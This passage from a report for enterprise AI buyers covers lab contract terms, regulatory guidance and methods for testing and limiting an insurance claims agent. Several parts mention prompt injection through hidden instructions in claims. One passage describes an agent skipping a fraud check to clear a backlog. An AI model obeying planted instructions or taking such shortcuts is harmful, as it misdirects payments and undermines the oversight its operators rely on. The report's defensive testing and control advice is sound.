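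| Limit on liability | Fees from the previous 12 months, except for indemnities | Payments from the previous 12 months, except for indemnities, gross negligence, wilful misconduct and unpaid fees |
| Lawsuits the lab will cover | Claims that the service or its outputs infringe intellectual property | Claims that the service infringes intellectual property; separate terms add outputs |
| Lawsuits the customer must cover | Claims about its inputs, or about uses that break the usage policy and certain other terms | Claims about its applications, its content, or uses that break the agreement |
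| Notice of changes | 30 days for most changes to the terms; no promise of notice when a model changes | Notice when an update materially reduces functionality |

OpenAI has since issued a version dated January 1, 2026. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, finds that this version still has the 12-month limit and lets customers leave after a material reduction in service. A buyer should check the warranty in the version it accepts.

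The limit on liability can be small compared with the loss. Suppose the insurer builds its claims agent directly on a lab's model and pays the lab 25 cents for each of 10,000 emails a month, or $30,000 a year. At the 2% error rate used earlier, wrong payments would cost $192,000 a year even with a human reviewer. Even if the insurer proved that the lab had broken the contract, it could recover at most $30,000, less than a sixth of its loss.

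A breach would also be hard to prove, because both labs make the customer responsible for deciding whether outputs suit its purpose. Anthropic also requires customers to warn their users not to rely on factual statements without checking them. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, make the customer responsible for what an agent does on its behalf and for overseeing the agent in proportion to the possible consequences. The contract therefore leaves the insurer to judge whether the agent is safe to use on insurance claims, although it had hoped to rely on the lab's view.

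The indemnities cover a different kind of risk. The lab may defend the insurer and pay the damages if the agent copies a publisher's text into a letter and the publisher sues, but the lab's indemnity doesn't apply if a customer sues because the agent disclosed medical records. Under OpenAI's agreement, the insurer might have to defend OpenAI if the customer sued both companies, because the claim would concern the insurer's application.

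Even the cover for intellectual property has important exceptions. OpenAI withdraws its indemnity for outputs if the customer disabled or ignored relevant safety features, altered the output, or combined it with another company's products. Integrators routinely combine models with other software, so their lawyers should check how broadly the last exception applies.

The notice terms are also weak for a deployer with a slow approval process. After OpenAI announces that an update materially reduces functionality, the customer has five business days to decide whether to terminate. A company that took two months to approve the original model could hardly evaluate the new one in a week. An update that made the model more willing to approve doubtful claims might not count as a reduction in functionality.

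These are standard terms, and a large customer may get better ones. In OpenAI's agreement, a signed order form takes priority over the general terms. A bank with enough bargaining power could use the order form to secure 60 days' notice of model changes, the results of specified tests, or a higher limit on liability. A small firm that accepts the terms online is unlikely to get any of these.

### When a false safety claim has legal consequences

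A warranty is a promise about a product, and a seller who breaks it can owe damages even if the seller believed it. System cards are normally not warranties. Anthropic's direct terms, like its Bedrock terms, do not incorporate the cards, and they disclaim any warranty not stated in the terms.

OpenAI's warranty is more open to dispute. OpenAI defines documentation as any documentation it gives the customer or publishes, which could include a system card, but it might argue that the term covers only technical instructions. It also disclaims the accuracy of outputs. A buyer that cares about a particular result should have it written into the order form.

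Most statements in a card describe past tests. If a lab reports that a model failed in 3% of test scenarios, that remains true even if the model fails in 10% of a customer's cases. The customer would need a promise about its own use, such as a maximum error rate on an agreed sample of emails.

The buyer's legal position is different if the lab's statement was false when the lab made it. California law governs many US customers' contracts with both labs. In broad terms, it lets a buyer claim for misrepresentation if the buyer reasonably relied on an untrue statement of fact and lost money as a result. The lab must also have meant buyers to rely on the statement, and must have either known it was untrue or had no reasonable grounds to believe it. A report that every attack failed, when the lab knew that some had succeeded, could meet this test. A slogan such as "our safest model yet" is probably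 too vague. California law generally doesn't let a company use a contract to escape liability for its own fraud, so a disclaimer or a limit on liability might not protect the lab. The buyer would still need to show that it relied on the statement, and a dated approval file that cites the card would help.

Regulators can also act against false claims. The US Federal Trade Commission can pursue deceptive advertising without proving intent to deceive. In 2025 it took action against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The commission alleged that the detector was 53% accurate on general text. Texas had already settled with Pieces Technologies, which sells AI to hospitals, over its accuracy claims. California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable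 and made in good faith. But only the state's attorney general can seek penalties under that law, and an insurer's wrong payments would fall far short of its definition of catastrophic risk.

### Insurance and product liability

*Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, warns that a buyer's own insurance may no longer cover what the lab won't. Since January 1, 2026, insurers have been able to exclude generative AI from general liability policies by using standard wording from Verisk, which drafts policy language for US insurers. The exclusions are optional, so a company has to check its own policy at each renewal. General liability insurance mainly covers injuries, property damage, and wrongs such as defamation. Losses from bad professional decisions usually need separate cover, which may have its own exclusions.

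The article also cites a finding by Gallagher Re and MIT that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, though there were probably very few such cases in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The growth helps explain why insurers are cautious, but it is a poor guide to how likely any one deployer is to be sued.

Some insurers now sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025, for example, Armilla began offering policies through Lloyd's of London that can pay out when an AI tool performs much worse than it did in an initial assessment. This kind of policy needs a measured starting point, so a company that buys insurance to avoid testing may still have to test the system or have its insurer do it.

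The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. People can claim compensation from the manufacturer of a defective product without proving negligence, and the manufacturer cannot use a contract to exclude or limit what it owes them. The directive covers death, injury, property damage, and data loss, except where the property or data is used only for professional purposes.

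Suppose a company sells a home heating controller that runs on a lab's model, and a defect in the controller causes a fire. The homeowner could claim compensation from the company, which sold the controller under its own name. If the defect was in the model, the homeowner might also be able to claim from the lab as the maker of a component. The lab could defend itself by showing that the defect came from the controller's design. If the company pays the homeowner and then tries to recover the money from the lab, their contract may still limit how much it recovers. A court can consider how the manufacturer presented the product when judging whether it was defective, so safety claims could become evidence. The court can also order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses.

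The directive would not help the insurer recover the money it wrongly paid out, because it provides compensation only to individuals and doesn't cover purely financial losses. A policyholder whose claim the agent wrongly rejects would have to rely on the insurance contract or other law, and would normally pursue the insurer.

### Whether contracts can prevent harm

In *Why enterprise AI buyers must demand proof before signing*, the consultant Sweeney (2026) objects that a contract "only compensates you after the damage is done". Sweeney recalls that a major database supplier stopped developing software for a server platform in 2011, leaving customers with contracts but no practical alternative. The objection is strongest when money cannot repair the harm, for example if a hospital's summary leaves out an allergy. Deployers also remain exposed to claims from their own customers. Air Canada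 had to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed.

Contracts can also change what the parties do before anything goes wrong. A lab that must pay for copyright claims has a reason to choose its training data carefully and to filter outputs that copy protected work. OpenAI's customers have a reason to leave its filters on, because they could lose the indemnity if they disable them. A promise of 60 days' notice before a model changes would give a deployer time to find new faults before its customers do. Sweeney similarly proposes that part of the vendor's payment depend on agreed results.

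Under the current standard terms, this incentive is probably weak for ordinary errors. If a false claim affected 5,000 customers who each paid $30,000 a year, the lab could in theory owe $150 million. But both labs require individual arbitration and rule out class actions, and few companies would go through arbitration to recover $30,000 or less. The fear of losing customers is likely to matter more. Anthropic's customers can end their contracts at any time with notice, although this threatens the lab only if they can switch to another provider.

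The trade groups say that banks lack the bargaining power to obtain test results, but a bank would need the same power to obtain a useful warranty or a higher limit on liability. Relying on documents and contracts therefore works best for low-stakes uses, where a small buyer can absorb the loss, and for large buyers who can negotiate. A small bank with a high-stakes use gets little protection from either the documents or the contract, unless banks negotiate together. Trade groups could seek standard clauses on notice and test results for all their members, just as they propose to share the questions.

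## The case for testing the claims again

A small buyer that can't get a useful warranty from a lab can still test how the product handles the buyer's own work. People who favour such testing treat a safety claim as evidence about the lab's test. If a lab reports that its model resisted 99% of prompt injection attacks, the buyer learns how one version of the model, running in the lab's software, handled the attacks that the lab chose, but not whether the model will resist a claimant who hides instructions in a repair bill. They argue that only a test in the buyer's own use can show that the product is fit for that use.

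Buyers have reason to test a lab's claims again because even an honest, careful lab has never seen the insurer's policies, the integrator's software or the customers' emails. Whether the extra evidence is worth its cost depends on how many cases the buyer has to test and how much it could lose.

### Guidance from US bank regulators

Banking has the most developed version of this view. Banks have long used statistical models for decisions such as who gets a loan, and they buy many of these models from suppliers. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued guidance on how to check such models. On April 17, 2026, they and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with new guidance, published in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (usually called SR 26-2).

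Under SR 26-2, a bank normally validates a model before first using it. Validators check whether the design and data suit the model's purpose, and they compare its outputs with actual outcomes, such as predicted loan defaults with the defaults that occurred. The bank then keeps monitoring the model because customers and markets change. If the bank urgently needs a model before validation is complete, it can limit the model's use or monitor it more closely in the meantime.

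In the passage on suppliers, the agencies accept that a supplier may withhold its code, data and methods, but they still consider it important to validate the product. The bank can do this itself or hire someone. A bank that can't see inside a model will probably have to rely heavily on comparing its outputs with actual results, which requires no access to the code. The same applies to frontier models. An insurer whose assistant runs on an Anthropic model can't inspect the training data, but it can check whether the assistant recommended the right payments.

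SR 26-2 applies to frontier models only by analogy. The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI because both are new and changing quickly. They also define a model as a method that produces quantitative estimates, which hardly describes an assistant that writes letters. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring it. *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC's bulletin on the new guidance, says the agencies planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

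The footnote with the exclusion also tells banks to use their own risk management to choose controls for whatever the guidance leaves out, so the agencies did not intend the exclusion as permission to leave an AI assistant untested. One of their reasons for validating ordinary models is that the same model can carry different risks at two banks. That reason applies strongly to frontier models, because one customer may use a model to summarise meetings and another to pay claims, while banks that buy the same credit model at least use it for the same job.

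### Singapore's guidelines

The AI risk management guidelines that the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued on October 7, 2026, cover frontier models directly. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, and MAS plans to consult in 2027 on whether agents need further guidance, according to Tan's *MAS issues AI risk management guidelines for Singapore finance sector* (2026). Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) reports that firms can adapt their approach to their own risks. But firms remain accountable for the AI in the services they deliver, even if another company developed or runs it, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026).

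According to Lexplosion Solutions' *Navigating AI Risk Management In Financial Institutions In Singapore* (2026), the November 2025 draft would have a firm test third-party AI in its own use and with its own data, in proportion to how much depended on the system. The firm would add compensatory tests if the supplier disclosed too little. *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024) had already set out good practices that MAS found when it reviewed how selected banks manage AI. A summary on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, lists compensatory testing among the measures MAS suggested for third-party AI. ASIFMA objected to parts of the 2025 draft but strongly supported its overall aim.

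Firms that planned around the draft should check their plans for compensatory testing against the final text, because MAS changed at least the timetable. The draft gave firms 12 months to comply with everything. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, the final guidelines' expectations about oversight and risk management systems apply from October 7, 2027, and those about controls over an AI system's life cycle apply from October 7, 2028. The draft placed both testing and third-party AI among the life-cycle controls. If the final version does the same, a Singapore insurer has until October 2028 before MAS expects it to test a lab's model in this way, though an insurer that plans to use a claims agent in 2027 would be unwise to wait that long.

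In *From principles to practice*, its analysis of the draft, the law firm Hogan Lovells describes the expectations as non-binding but thinks MAS is increasingly likely to look at AI governance during inspections. The expectations therefore have more practical force than SR 26-2, since a Singapore firm may have to explain to an inspector why it didn't test.

### What to do when a supplier won't answer

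MAS also led Project MindForge, in which 24 banks, insurers, technology companies and other organisations worked out how to manage AI risk in practice. In March 2026, MAS published a toolkit that includes a 173-page operational handbook. The law firm Linklaters notes that a shorter handbook for executives accompanies it.

According to Fintech News Singapore's account of the handbook, suppliers often refuse to give details of their training data, and most firms have no written procedure for deciding whether to press them. The handbook offers three substitutes: an indemnity from the supplier, compensatory testing by the firm, or an attestation from a trusted outside body.

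The right substitute depends on what information is missing. If an insurer doesn't know how often an assistant misreads claims in Malay, it can test the assistant on such claims, but it wouldn't learn the answer from an indemnity. If it doesn't know which of the integrator's staff can read customers' files, an auditor could find out, but testing the assistant's answers wouldn't help. An indemnity makes most sense when the insurer can't easily investigate the question and the risk is mainly financial, as with whether the lab trained on copyrighted books.

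Fintech News Singapore recommends that firms write a one-page policy on which information they require, which substitutes they accept and who can approve a product when the answers are incomplete. The handbook supplies a template, the AI Card, for requesting a model's intended use, limitations, training data and monitoring. Fintech News Singapore also expects most suppliers to accept a clause requiring notice of significant changes. This seems optimistic for the labs, which promise little notice in their standard terms, but an integrator competing for a bank's business might accept it.

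Four firms contributed case studies to the toolkit. *MAS launches AI risk toolkit for financial institutions* (Yeo, 2026) describes one from DBS, a Singapore bank that keeps all its AI models in a central register and assesses each use by how much depends on it. DBS released CodeBuddy, an assistant that helps its programmers write code, in phases and kept people in charge of the results. A phased release is a kind of test, because faults show up while few people are using the tool. However, DBS developed CodeBuddy in-house, so it could probably examine more of it than an outside buyer could.

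In 2024 Prudential plc, an insurer that also contributed a case study, announced that it would try MedLM, a medical model from Google, on selected health insurance claims in Singapore and Malaysia over three to four months. One of its executives praised the early tests, though praise in an announcement is weak evidence of how often the model was wrong. Computer Weekly reports that Prudential also uses parallel runs lasting several months, particularly in claims processing. In a parallel run, staff handle claims as usual while the AI produces its own answers, so the company can compare the two before any customer depends on the AI.

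The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives similar advice to companies in every industry. Its voluntary 2024 profile for generative AI, NIST AI 600-1, suggests that an organisation reassess a third-party model's risks if it plans a use that the original testing did not cover, and again after fine-tuning the model or connecting it to a document search. It also warns against judging a system's abilities from narrow or anecdotal tests. The profile builds on NIST's general framework for AI risk, and NIST's playbook for that framework cites the OCC's 2021 handbook on model risk. The OCC withdrew that handbook in April 2026, so a company that follows the playbook's references should also use the newer guidance.

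### Testing an insurer's claims assistant

Together, these documents suggest a workable method, though none describes it completely. Suppose a large insurer receives 200,000 claims a month. An integrator offers it an assistant that reads each claim, looks up the customer's policy, writes a summary, and recommends paying the claim, rejecting it or passing it to a specialist. Staff make the final decision. In the underlying model's system card, the lab reports that the model correctly answered 99% of questions about long documents.

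The insurer first restates the claim with its conditions. It might write, "This version of the model, without other software, correctly answered 99% of the lab's questions about clean English documents." If the card doesn't state a condition, such as whether the documents included tables, the insurer writes "unknown". The restated claim is much more useful than the original because the insurer can use it to list how its own product differs from the lab's test.

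| The lab's test | The insurer's product | A possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Clean English text | Scanned forms, photographs and emails in several languages | The assistant misreads a date or an amount |
| The full document comes with each question | Search software finds the policy and passes on extracts | The search misses an amendment that removes the cover |
| Every question has an answer in the document | Some claims leave out important facts | The assistant guesses instead of asking |
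| The documents' writers gain nothing from the answers | Customers gain if the insurer pays | A misleading account or a hidden instruction changes the recommendation |
| One fixed version of the model | The lab or integrator can update the model | The test results no longer describe the product |

Next, the insurer needs a random sample of recent claims to estimate how often the assistant fails in ordinary work. It also needs a set of deliberately difficult claims, with contradictory documents, rare policies and planted instructions, to find out how the assistant fails. It should report the results for the two sets separately. If a quarter of the combined set were difficult claims, the overall failure rate wouldn't be accurate for either kind.

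The insurer can't treat last year's decisions as an answer key, because staff make mistakes too. It could have two experienced adjusters decide each claim without seeing the assistant's recommendation, and ask a third to settle disagreements. It also has to keep the test claims away from anyone who edits the assistant's instructions. Otherwise the integrator might fix how the assistant handles those claims and leave similar faults in how it handles others.

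The insurer then defines a failure and sets a pass mark before it sees any results. A failure might be a recommendation that would lead to the wrong payment, or a summary that omits a fact that would change the decision. A misspelled street name would not count. The pass mark should depend on how many failures the insurer can bear and how well its staff do without the assistant. If staff currently get 2% of claims wrong, an assistant with a 1% failure rate could be an improvement, although it may fail on different claims. Without a pass mark set in advance, a manager who wants the product can decide that a 1.8% failure rate is acceptable after seeing it.

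The test should cover the whole product, including the integrator's instructions, the search software, the lab's filters and the staff who review the results. An assistant built on an excellent model will still recommend the wrong payment if the search finds an expired policy. The reviewers need testing because people tend to accept a computer's recommendation, which is called automation bias, especially when they are tired. MAS's draft asked firms to take account of both automation bias and decision fatigue. The insurer could plant 50 wrong recommendations in a normal week's work and count how many the staff catch. If they catch 40, the best estimate of their catch rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 66% to 90%.

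Finally, the insurer records its decision. The file should include the model version, the integrator's release, the date of the system card, how the insurer chose its test cases, every failure, and the person who accepted the remaining risk. It should also list the changes that would reopen the decision and require a new test, such as a new model, different instructions for the assistant, another language, or permission to make payments without staff approval. This list keeps a department from gradually expanding the assistant's job beyond what the insurer tested.

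### How many cases are enough

Suppose the insurer tests the assistant on 300 randomly chosen claims and finds no failures. This result is weaker evidence of a very low failure rate than the insurer might think.

If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that one claim goes well is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* independent claims all go well is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, the insurer looks for the *p* at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

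(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

For small failure rates, the solution is very close to 3 divided by *n*. With 300 clean cases, *p* is about 3/300, or 1%, so the insurer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. At 200,000 claims a month, a 1% failure rate would mean 2,000 failures a month.

| Clean cases | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a month at that limit |
|---|---|---|
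| 60 | 5% | 10,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 2,000 |
| 600 | 0.5% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 200 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 20 |

The last column gives upper limits, not predictions. An assistant that passes 300 cases may fail far less than 1% of the time, but the test can't show this. The insurer needs ten times as many cases to lower the limit tenfold. One failure in 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

The calculation also rests on assumptions that a hurried test can easily violate. The most important is that the test claims are a random sample of the kinds of claims the assistant will handle later. If the integrator picks 300 typical claims, it will learn little about how the assistant handles unusual ones. A sample from a quiet spring may not represent the weeks after a flood, when the claims are different and staff have less time to review them.

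The cases also have to be independent. Suppose the 300 claims come from 60 customers, and the assistant tends to get all of a customer's claims right or all of them wrong. The insurer then has closer to 60 cases than 300, and its upper limit is nearer 5%. Running the same claim ten times shows whether the assistant answers consistently, but does not produce ten independent cases.

The people who grade the test have to notice the failures. If they overlook one in five, 300 cases with no recorded failures support an upper limit on the failure rate of about 1.25% instead of 1%. The product must also stay the same throughout the test. If the integrator changes the assistant's instructions halfway through, the insurer has tested two products with about 150 cases each.

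A good average can hide a bad result for a small group. If 2% of the insurer's customers write in Tamil, a random sample of 300 claims will contain about six of theirs. Six cases without a failure only rule out failure rates above 39%. To show that the assistant works for these customers, the insurer has to add extra Tamil claims to the sample and report their results separately.

Random sampling doesn't work for fraud. A fraudster can try different hidden instructions until one succeeds and then use it hundreds of times, so the share of sampled claims that contain a successful attack this month doesn't reliably predict next month's share. The insurer needs people who try to break the assistant, and it should still limit what a successful attack could achieve.

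A test that allows no failures can also reject good products. Suppose the insurer wants to show that the failure rate is below 1%, and the assistant's true rate is 0.25%. The assistant would have a 47% chance of completing 300 cases without a failure. If the insurer instead tests 775 cases and allows up to three failures, a pass supports the same 1% limit, and the assistant's chance of passing rises to 87%. The insurer has to choose this rule before the test. If it started with 300 cases, saw a failure, and kept adding cases until the result looked acceptable, the 95% confidence would no longer hold.

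Some of the testing can happen after launch. The insurer could approve the assistant after 775 cases, with staff still deciding every claim, and then have experts check 300 random claims each month. Ten months without a failure would add 3,000 clean cases. The insurer could reasonably consider letting the assistant pay small claims by itself only after that, and only if neither the model nor the claims had changed much.

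### When testing is worth the cost

Experts' time is probably the largest expense. If an adjuster costs $60 an hour and needs ten minutes per case, each case costs $10. A 3,000-case test then costs $30,000, or more if several adjusters check each case.

The $30,000 test is cheap for the large insurer. Suppose its staff catch four out of five failures and each missed failure costs $400. The insurer would lose $160,000 a month at a 1% failure rate, compared with $16,000 at 0.1%. If the test keeps the insurer from buying the worse product, the savings will cover the test in less than a week.

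A small insurer with 1,000 claims a month, but the same staff and cost per failure, would lose $800 a month at a 1% failure rate and $80 at 0.1%. Spending $30,000 to tell these products apart would take more than three years to pay off, and the lab will probably replace the model long before then. A 300-case test for $3,000 makes much more sense. It could reveal a product that fails 5% of the time, which would cost the insurer $4,000 a month. Some tests are therefore too expensive for some buyers, but that doesn't justify skipping testing altogether when the product handles real claims.

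A lack of access is harder to fix with money. A buyer can test the product's answers through its normal interface, but may not be able to see which model produced them, turn off a filter, or freeze the version. Its contract may also forbid attempts to break the safeguards without permission, as OpenAI's does. The insurer can ask the integrator for a test account, a fixed model version and written permission for specified attacks. If the integrator refuses all three, the insurer should take that as a reason to limit what the product can do.

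### Independent assessment for buyers who cannot test

A small clinic or a local insurer may have no one who can design a test. SR 26-2 lets outside parties validate a bank's models, and the MindForge handbook accepts an attestation from an outside body. Gartner, a firm that advises companies on technology purchases, recommends that buyers require an independent assessment. Buyers learn different things from an assessment depending on whether the assessor examined the lab, the model or the finished product.

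*Frontier AI Auditing* concentrates on the labs. It proposes giving auditors secure access to labs' unpublished information so that they can verify safety claims and examine security and decision-making. It sets out four levels of assurance. At the highest, auditors would check a lab continuously and in ways that could detect attempts to deceive them. A buyer could use such an audit to decide whether to believe a system card, but it would not show an insurer whether the integrator's search software finds the right policy.

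Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. Like California's law, it mainly addresses severe risks to the public, so the insurer should not expect an audit report to cover wrong payments.

Many suppliers already advertise certification under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews that an organisation uses to manage its AI. Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025. Certification shows that an outside body checked whether the company has these processes and follows them. It does not certify any model, and two assistants from the same certified company could have failure rates of 0.1% and 10%. The certificate is still useful because a supplier with a working process for handling complaints is more likely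 to fix the worse assistant. The buyer should check which parts of the company it covers.

Assessments of the finished product would help a small buyer most, but the methods are still new. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) finds that few existing resources examine both how an organisation built and deployed a system and what results it produces, and that few come with evidence that they work in practice. The paper presents a framework to fill these gaps and reports early tests of it. A buyer that asks only for "an independent assessment" could receive a review of the supplier's paperwork, so it should also ask for the failure rate on a described sample of cases.

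Even a thorough assessor has a conflict of interest if the supplier pays, because choosing easier tests or softening the wording could help it get hired again. METR took no payment for its work on Opus 5.5 but still depended on Anthropic for access. Companies have long paid their own financial auditors, and investors still find the audits useful, partly because the law requires auditors to be independent and lets investors sue some careless ones. AI assessors mostly work without comparable rules, so a buyer should ask who paid, who chose the tests, and whether the supplier could stop publication.

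Buyers could also pay the assessor themselves. If 50 small insurers used the same integrator's assistant and each contributed $2,000, they would have $100,000. At $10 a case, reviewing 3,000 claims would cost $30,000, leaving $70,000 for an expert to design the test and attack the product. The assessor would draw claims from all 50 companies, so the result would describe their combined business. An insurer that specialises in fishing boats would still want to run a small test of its own. The arrangement resembles the shared questionnaire that the US trade groups proposed, except that the members would share test results as well as the supplier's answers.

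The hardest problem is that both kinds of test go out of date. Anthropic releases models so often that an annual model audit could describe a version most customers had stopped using. Audits of a company's processes stay current longer, because a lab doesn't overhaul its security practices with each release.

A buyer can reduce the cost of retesting by saving its test cases. When a new version arrives, the insurer can run the same 3,000 claims through it and compare the answers with the old ones. If 5% of the answers differ in a way that could affect the decision, experts have to review only those 150 claims, which costs $1,500 instead of $30,000. The insurer should replace some of the claims each time and hide all of them from the integrator, because a test stops being useful once the supplier has tuned the product to pass it.

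## The case for setting limits by possible harm, whatever the lab claims

Even if the insurer retests every new version, some failures will be too rare to show up in its sample. If an assistant makes a disastrous mistake once in 50,000 claims, a test of 3,000 claims will miss it about 94% of the time. The lab can run many more tests, but not inside the insurer's systems. On the third view, the buyer should therefore assume that the system will fail at some point and limit the damage it could do. The buyer restricts the data the system can read, the actions it can take and the money it can spend. It also requires a person's approval for irreversible actions and keeps a way to stop or replace the system.

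An agent can also cause harm without malfunctioning. Galletti (2026), in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems*, warns that an agent may take an unexpected step towards its assigned goal and create a weakness that staff struggle to spot in real time. The harm can grow as the agent keeps working in the bank's systems. For instance, a claims agent told to clear a backlog might skip a slow fraud check. A test that counted only wrong payments could record this as a success.

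### How limits change the calculation

If an agent runs *n* times a month, fails with probability *p* on each run, and costs *L* per failure, its expected monthly loss is *n* × *p* × *L*. Testing gives the buyer a better estimate of *p*, and limits reduce *L*.

Suppose the claims agent can read every customer's medical records, and one bad run could expose them all at a cost of $5 million. The agent runs 10,000 times a month, and the insurer will accept an expected loss of $1,000 a month. The leak rate has to be at most 1 in 50 million runs. A test with no leaks supports an upper limit on the leak rate of about 3 divided by the number of cases, so the insurer would need 150 million cases without a leak. That is 1,250 years of its emails.

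If the agent can open only the file of the customer whose claim it is handling, a bad run exposes one person. If each leak costs $500, the acceptable rate rises to 1 in 5,000, and 15,000 cases without a leak would be enough. That is still a large test, but the insurer receives that many emails in six weeks.

Spending limits have to cover total spending as well as each payment, because a fraudster can reuse a hidden instruction that works. With a daily limit of $8,000, a fraud costs at most $8,000 if staff discover it the same day and $56,000 if they take a week.

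Where the insurer puts the limit also matters. If it only writes "never pay more than $200" in the agent's instructions, the limit depends on the model following them. If the payment system rejects any larger payment, the limit holds even when an attacker controls the model.

A way to stop the agent is useful only if the work can continue without it. An insurer that has dismissed its adjusters can switch off the agent, but then it can't pay any claims. To avoid this, an insurer could keep enough trained staff to handle urgent claims, and practise working without the agent for a day every few months. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that the Bank of England and the European Central Bank are pressing banks to improve their recovery plans because of advances in AI.

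### The OCC's framework for bank examiners

On November 4, 2026, the OCC published a framework for US bank examiners, built on similar reasoning, with its *Super Intelligence* (2026). The framework mainly concerns generative and agentic AI, which SR 26-2 left out. "Super Intelligence" is the government's new term for AI and comes from an executive order published in October 2026. The term covers ordinary chatbots and simple agents, and does not mean that a system is smarter than people.

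The OCC sorts sixteen components into six groups, which it calls pillars. Human oversight and cybersecurity each belong to two groups.

| Group | What examiners consider | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | What follows if an output or action is unfit for its purpose | Risk classification and criticality assessment |
| Control | What prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions | Human oversight, model risk management, data governance, privacy, compliance, cybersecurity |
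| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable | Governance and accountability, human oversight, performance monitoring, reporting and transparency |
| Resilience | How the bank contains a failure, recovers and keeps working | Operational resilience, cybersecurity |
| Assurance | What evidence shows that the controls still work | Testing, documentation and auditability, third-party and vendor risk, internal audit and independent challenge |

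Under the OCC's main principle, controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of failure or misuse grow. A bank may classify a use by those consequences, by how much agency it gives the system, and by how closely people oversee it, rather than by how advanced the technology is. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents, because the agent's mistakes can move money immediately, while a bad draft has no effect until someone uses it. The OCC used AI in a similar way to help prepare the framework, and a person reviewed, edited and approved the text.

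Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists more detailed factors that a bank could use to classify a system. Most describe how the bank uses the model, such as whether the system's actions are reversible, how sensitive its data is, how broad its permissions are, and which other systems depend on it. Two others, explainability and provenance (where the system came from), depend partly on the supplier, so the lab still has some influence on the classification.

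The OCC places third-party and vendor risk in the assurance group, alongside testing and audit. A system card belongs there because it is evidence about whether controls work. It would be a weak reason to move a payments agent into a lower risk class, because the agent could still send the same amount of money to the wrong person.

The framework ends with an illustrative method for sorting systems and agents into risk tiers, but a bank can draw its own tiers differently. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the framework sets no enforceable standards, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Examiners may still ask about the same matters. Tolomia (2026) reports that AI now comes up in every routine examination by the OCC and the Federal Reserve, though mostly for fact-finding.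 Anand and colleagues' sources say regulators have been asking banks whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems.

### State examiners and the EU AI Act

State regulators had published their own guide for examiners about seven weeks earlier. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the guide contains questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use, and that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. The guide covers generative AI, according to *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (PYMNTS, 2026). *State Bank Regulators Give Examiners a Road Map for AI Oversight* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes it as an early definition of AI oversight for both banks and financial technology companies.

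Both sets of examiners therefore have tiers to use, but the state guide may be more useful to a small bank. The bank can prepare the documents it lists before an examination, and show a reluctant supplier that examiners may ask for them. Banks already use the 2023 interagency guidance on suppliers this way.

The EU AI Act is stricter and less flexible. Article 26 places binding duties on deployers of high-risk systems, and whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its purpose. The Act's list of high-risk purposes includes assessing people's creditworthiness and pricing their life or health insurance, but not paying car insurance claims. Under the OCC's approach, a bank could put a payments agent in its highest risk class even if the agent's purpose isn't on the Act's list.

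A deployer of a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions for use and assign trained people with the authority to oversee it. It must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and ensure that input data it controls is relevant and representative. If it has reason to think the system poses a serious risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. The EU has postponed these duties for the listed purposes from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027. For most companies, fines can then reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

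The provider in Article 26 is whoever supplies the finished high-risk system, so it is often the integrator rather than the lab. A European deployer has a legal duty to follow the provider's instructions, so it can't ignore the provider's documents even if it distrusts every claim in them.

### One model, two decisions

Suppose two departments of the insurer want to use the same model and submit the same system card. The complaints department wants it to draft replies, which staff will edit and send. The claims department wants an agent that reads emails, opens any customer's file and makes payments of any size.

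| | Drafting replies | Paying claims |
|---|---|---|
| Serious failure | A draft promises a refund the customer isn't owed | A hidden instruction sends large payments to a fraudster |
| Chance to correct it | Staff can edit the draft before sending it | The money may be gone before anyone notices |
| Data within reach | The complaint and the customer's policy | Every customer's file |
| Who acts | An employee | The agent |
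| Decision | Approve, with spot checks | Refuse as proposed |

A better system card would not reverse the second decision. If the lab halved the rate at which hidden instructions succeed, an attacker might need twice as many attempts but could still steal the same amount. The department could instead propose an agent that opens one file at a time, pays up to $200, and passes larger claims to staff. The insurer might approve that agent even if it ran on an older model.

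The first approval also depends on staff reading the drafts before sending them. If they stop, a person is no longer really making the decision, and the insurer should classify the use again.

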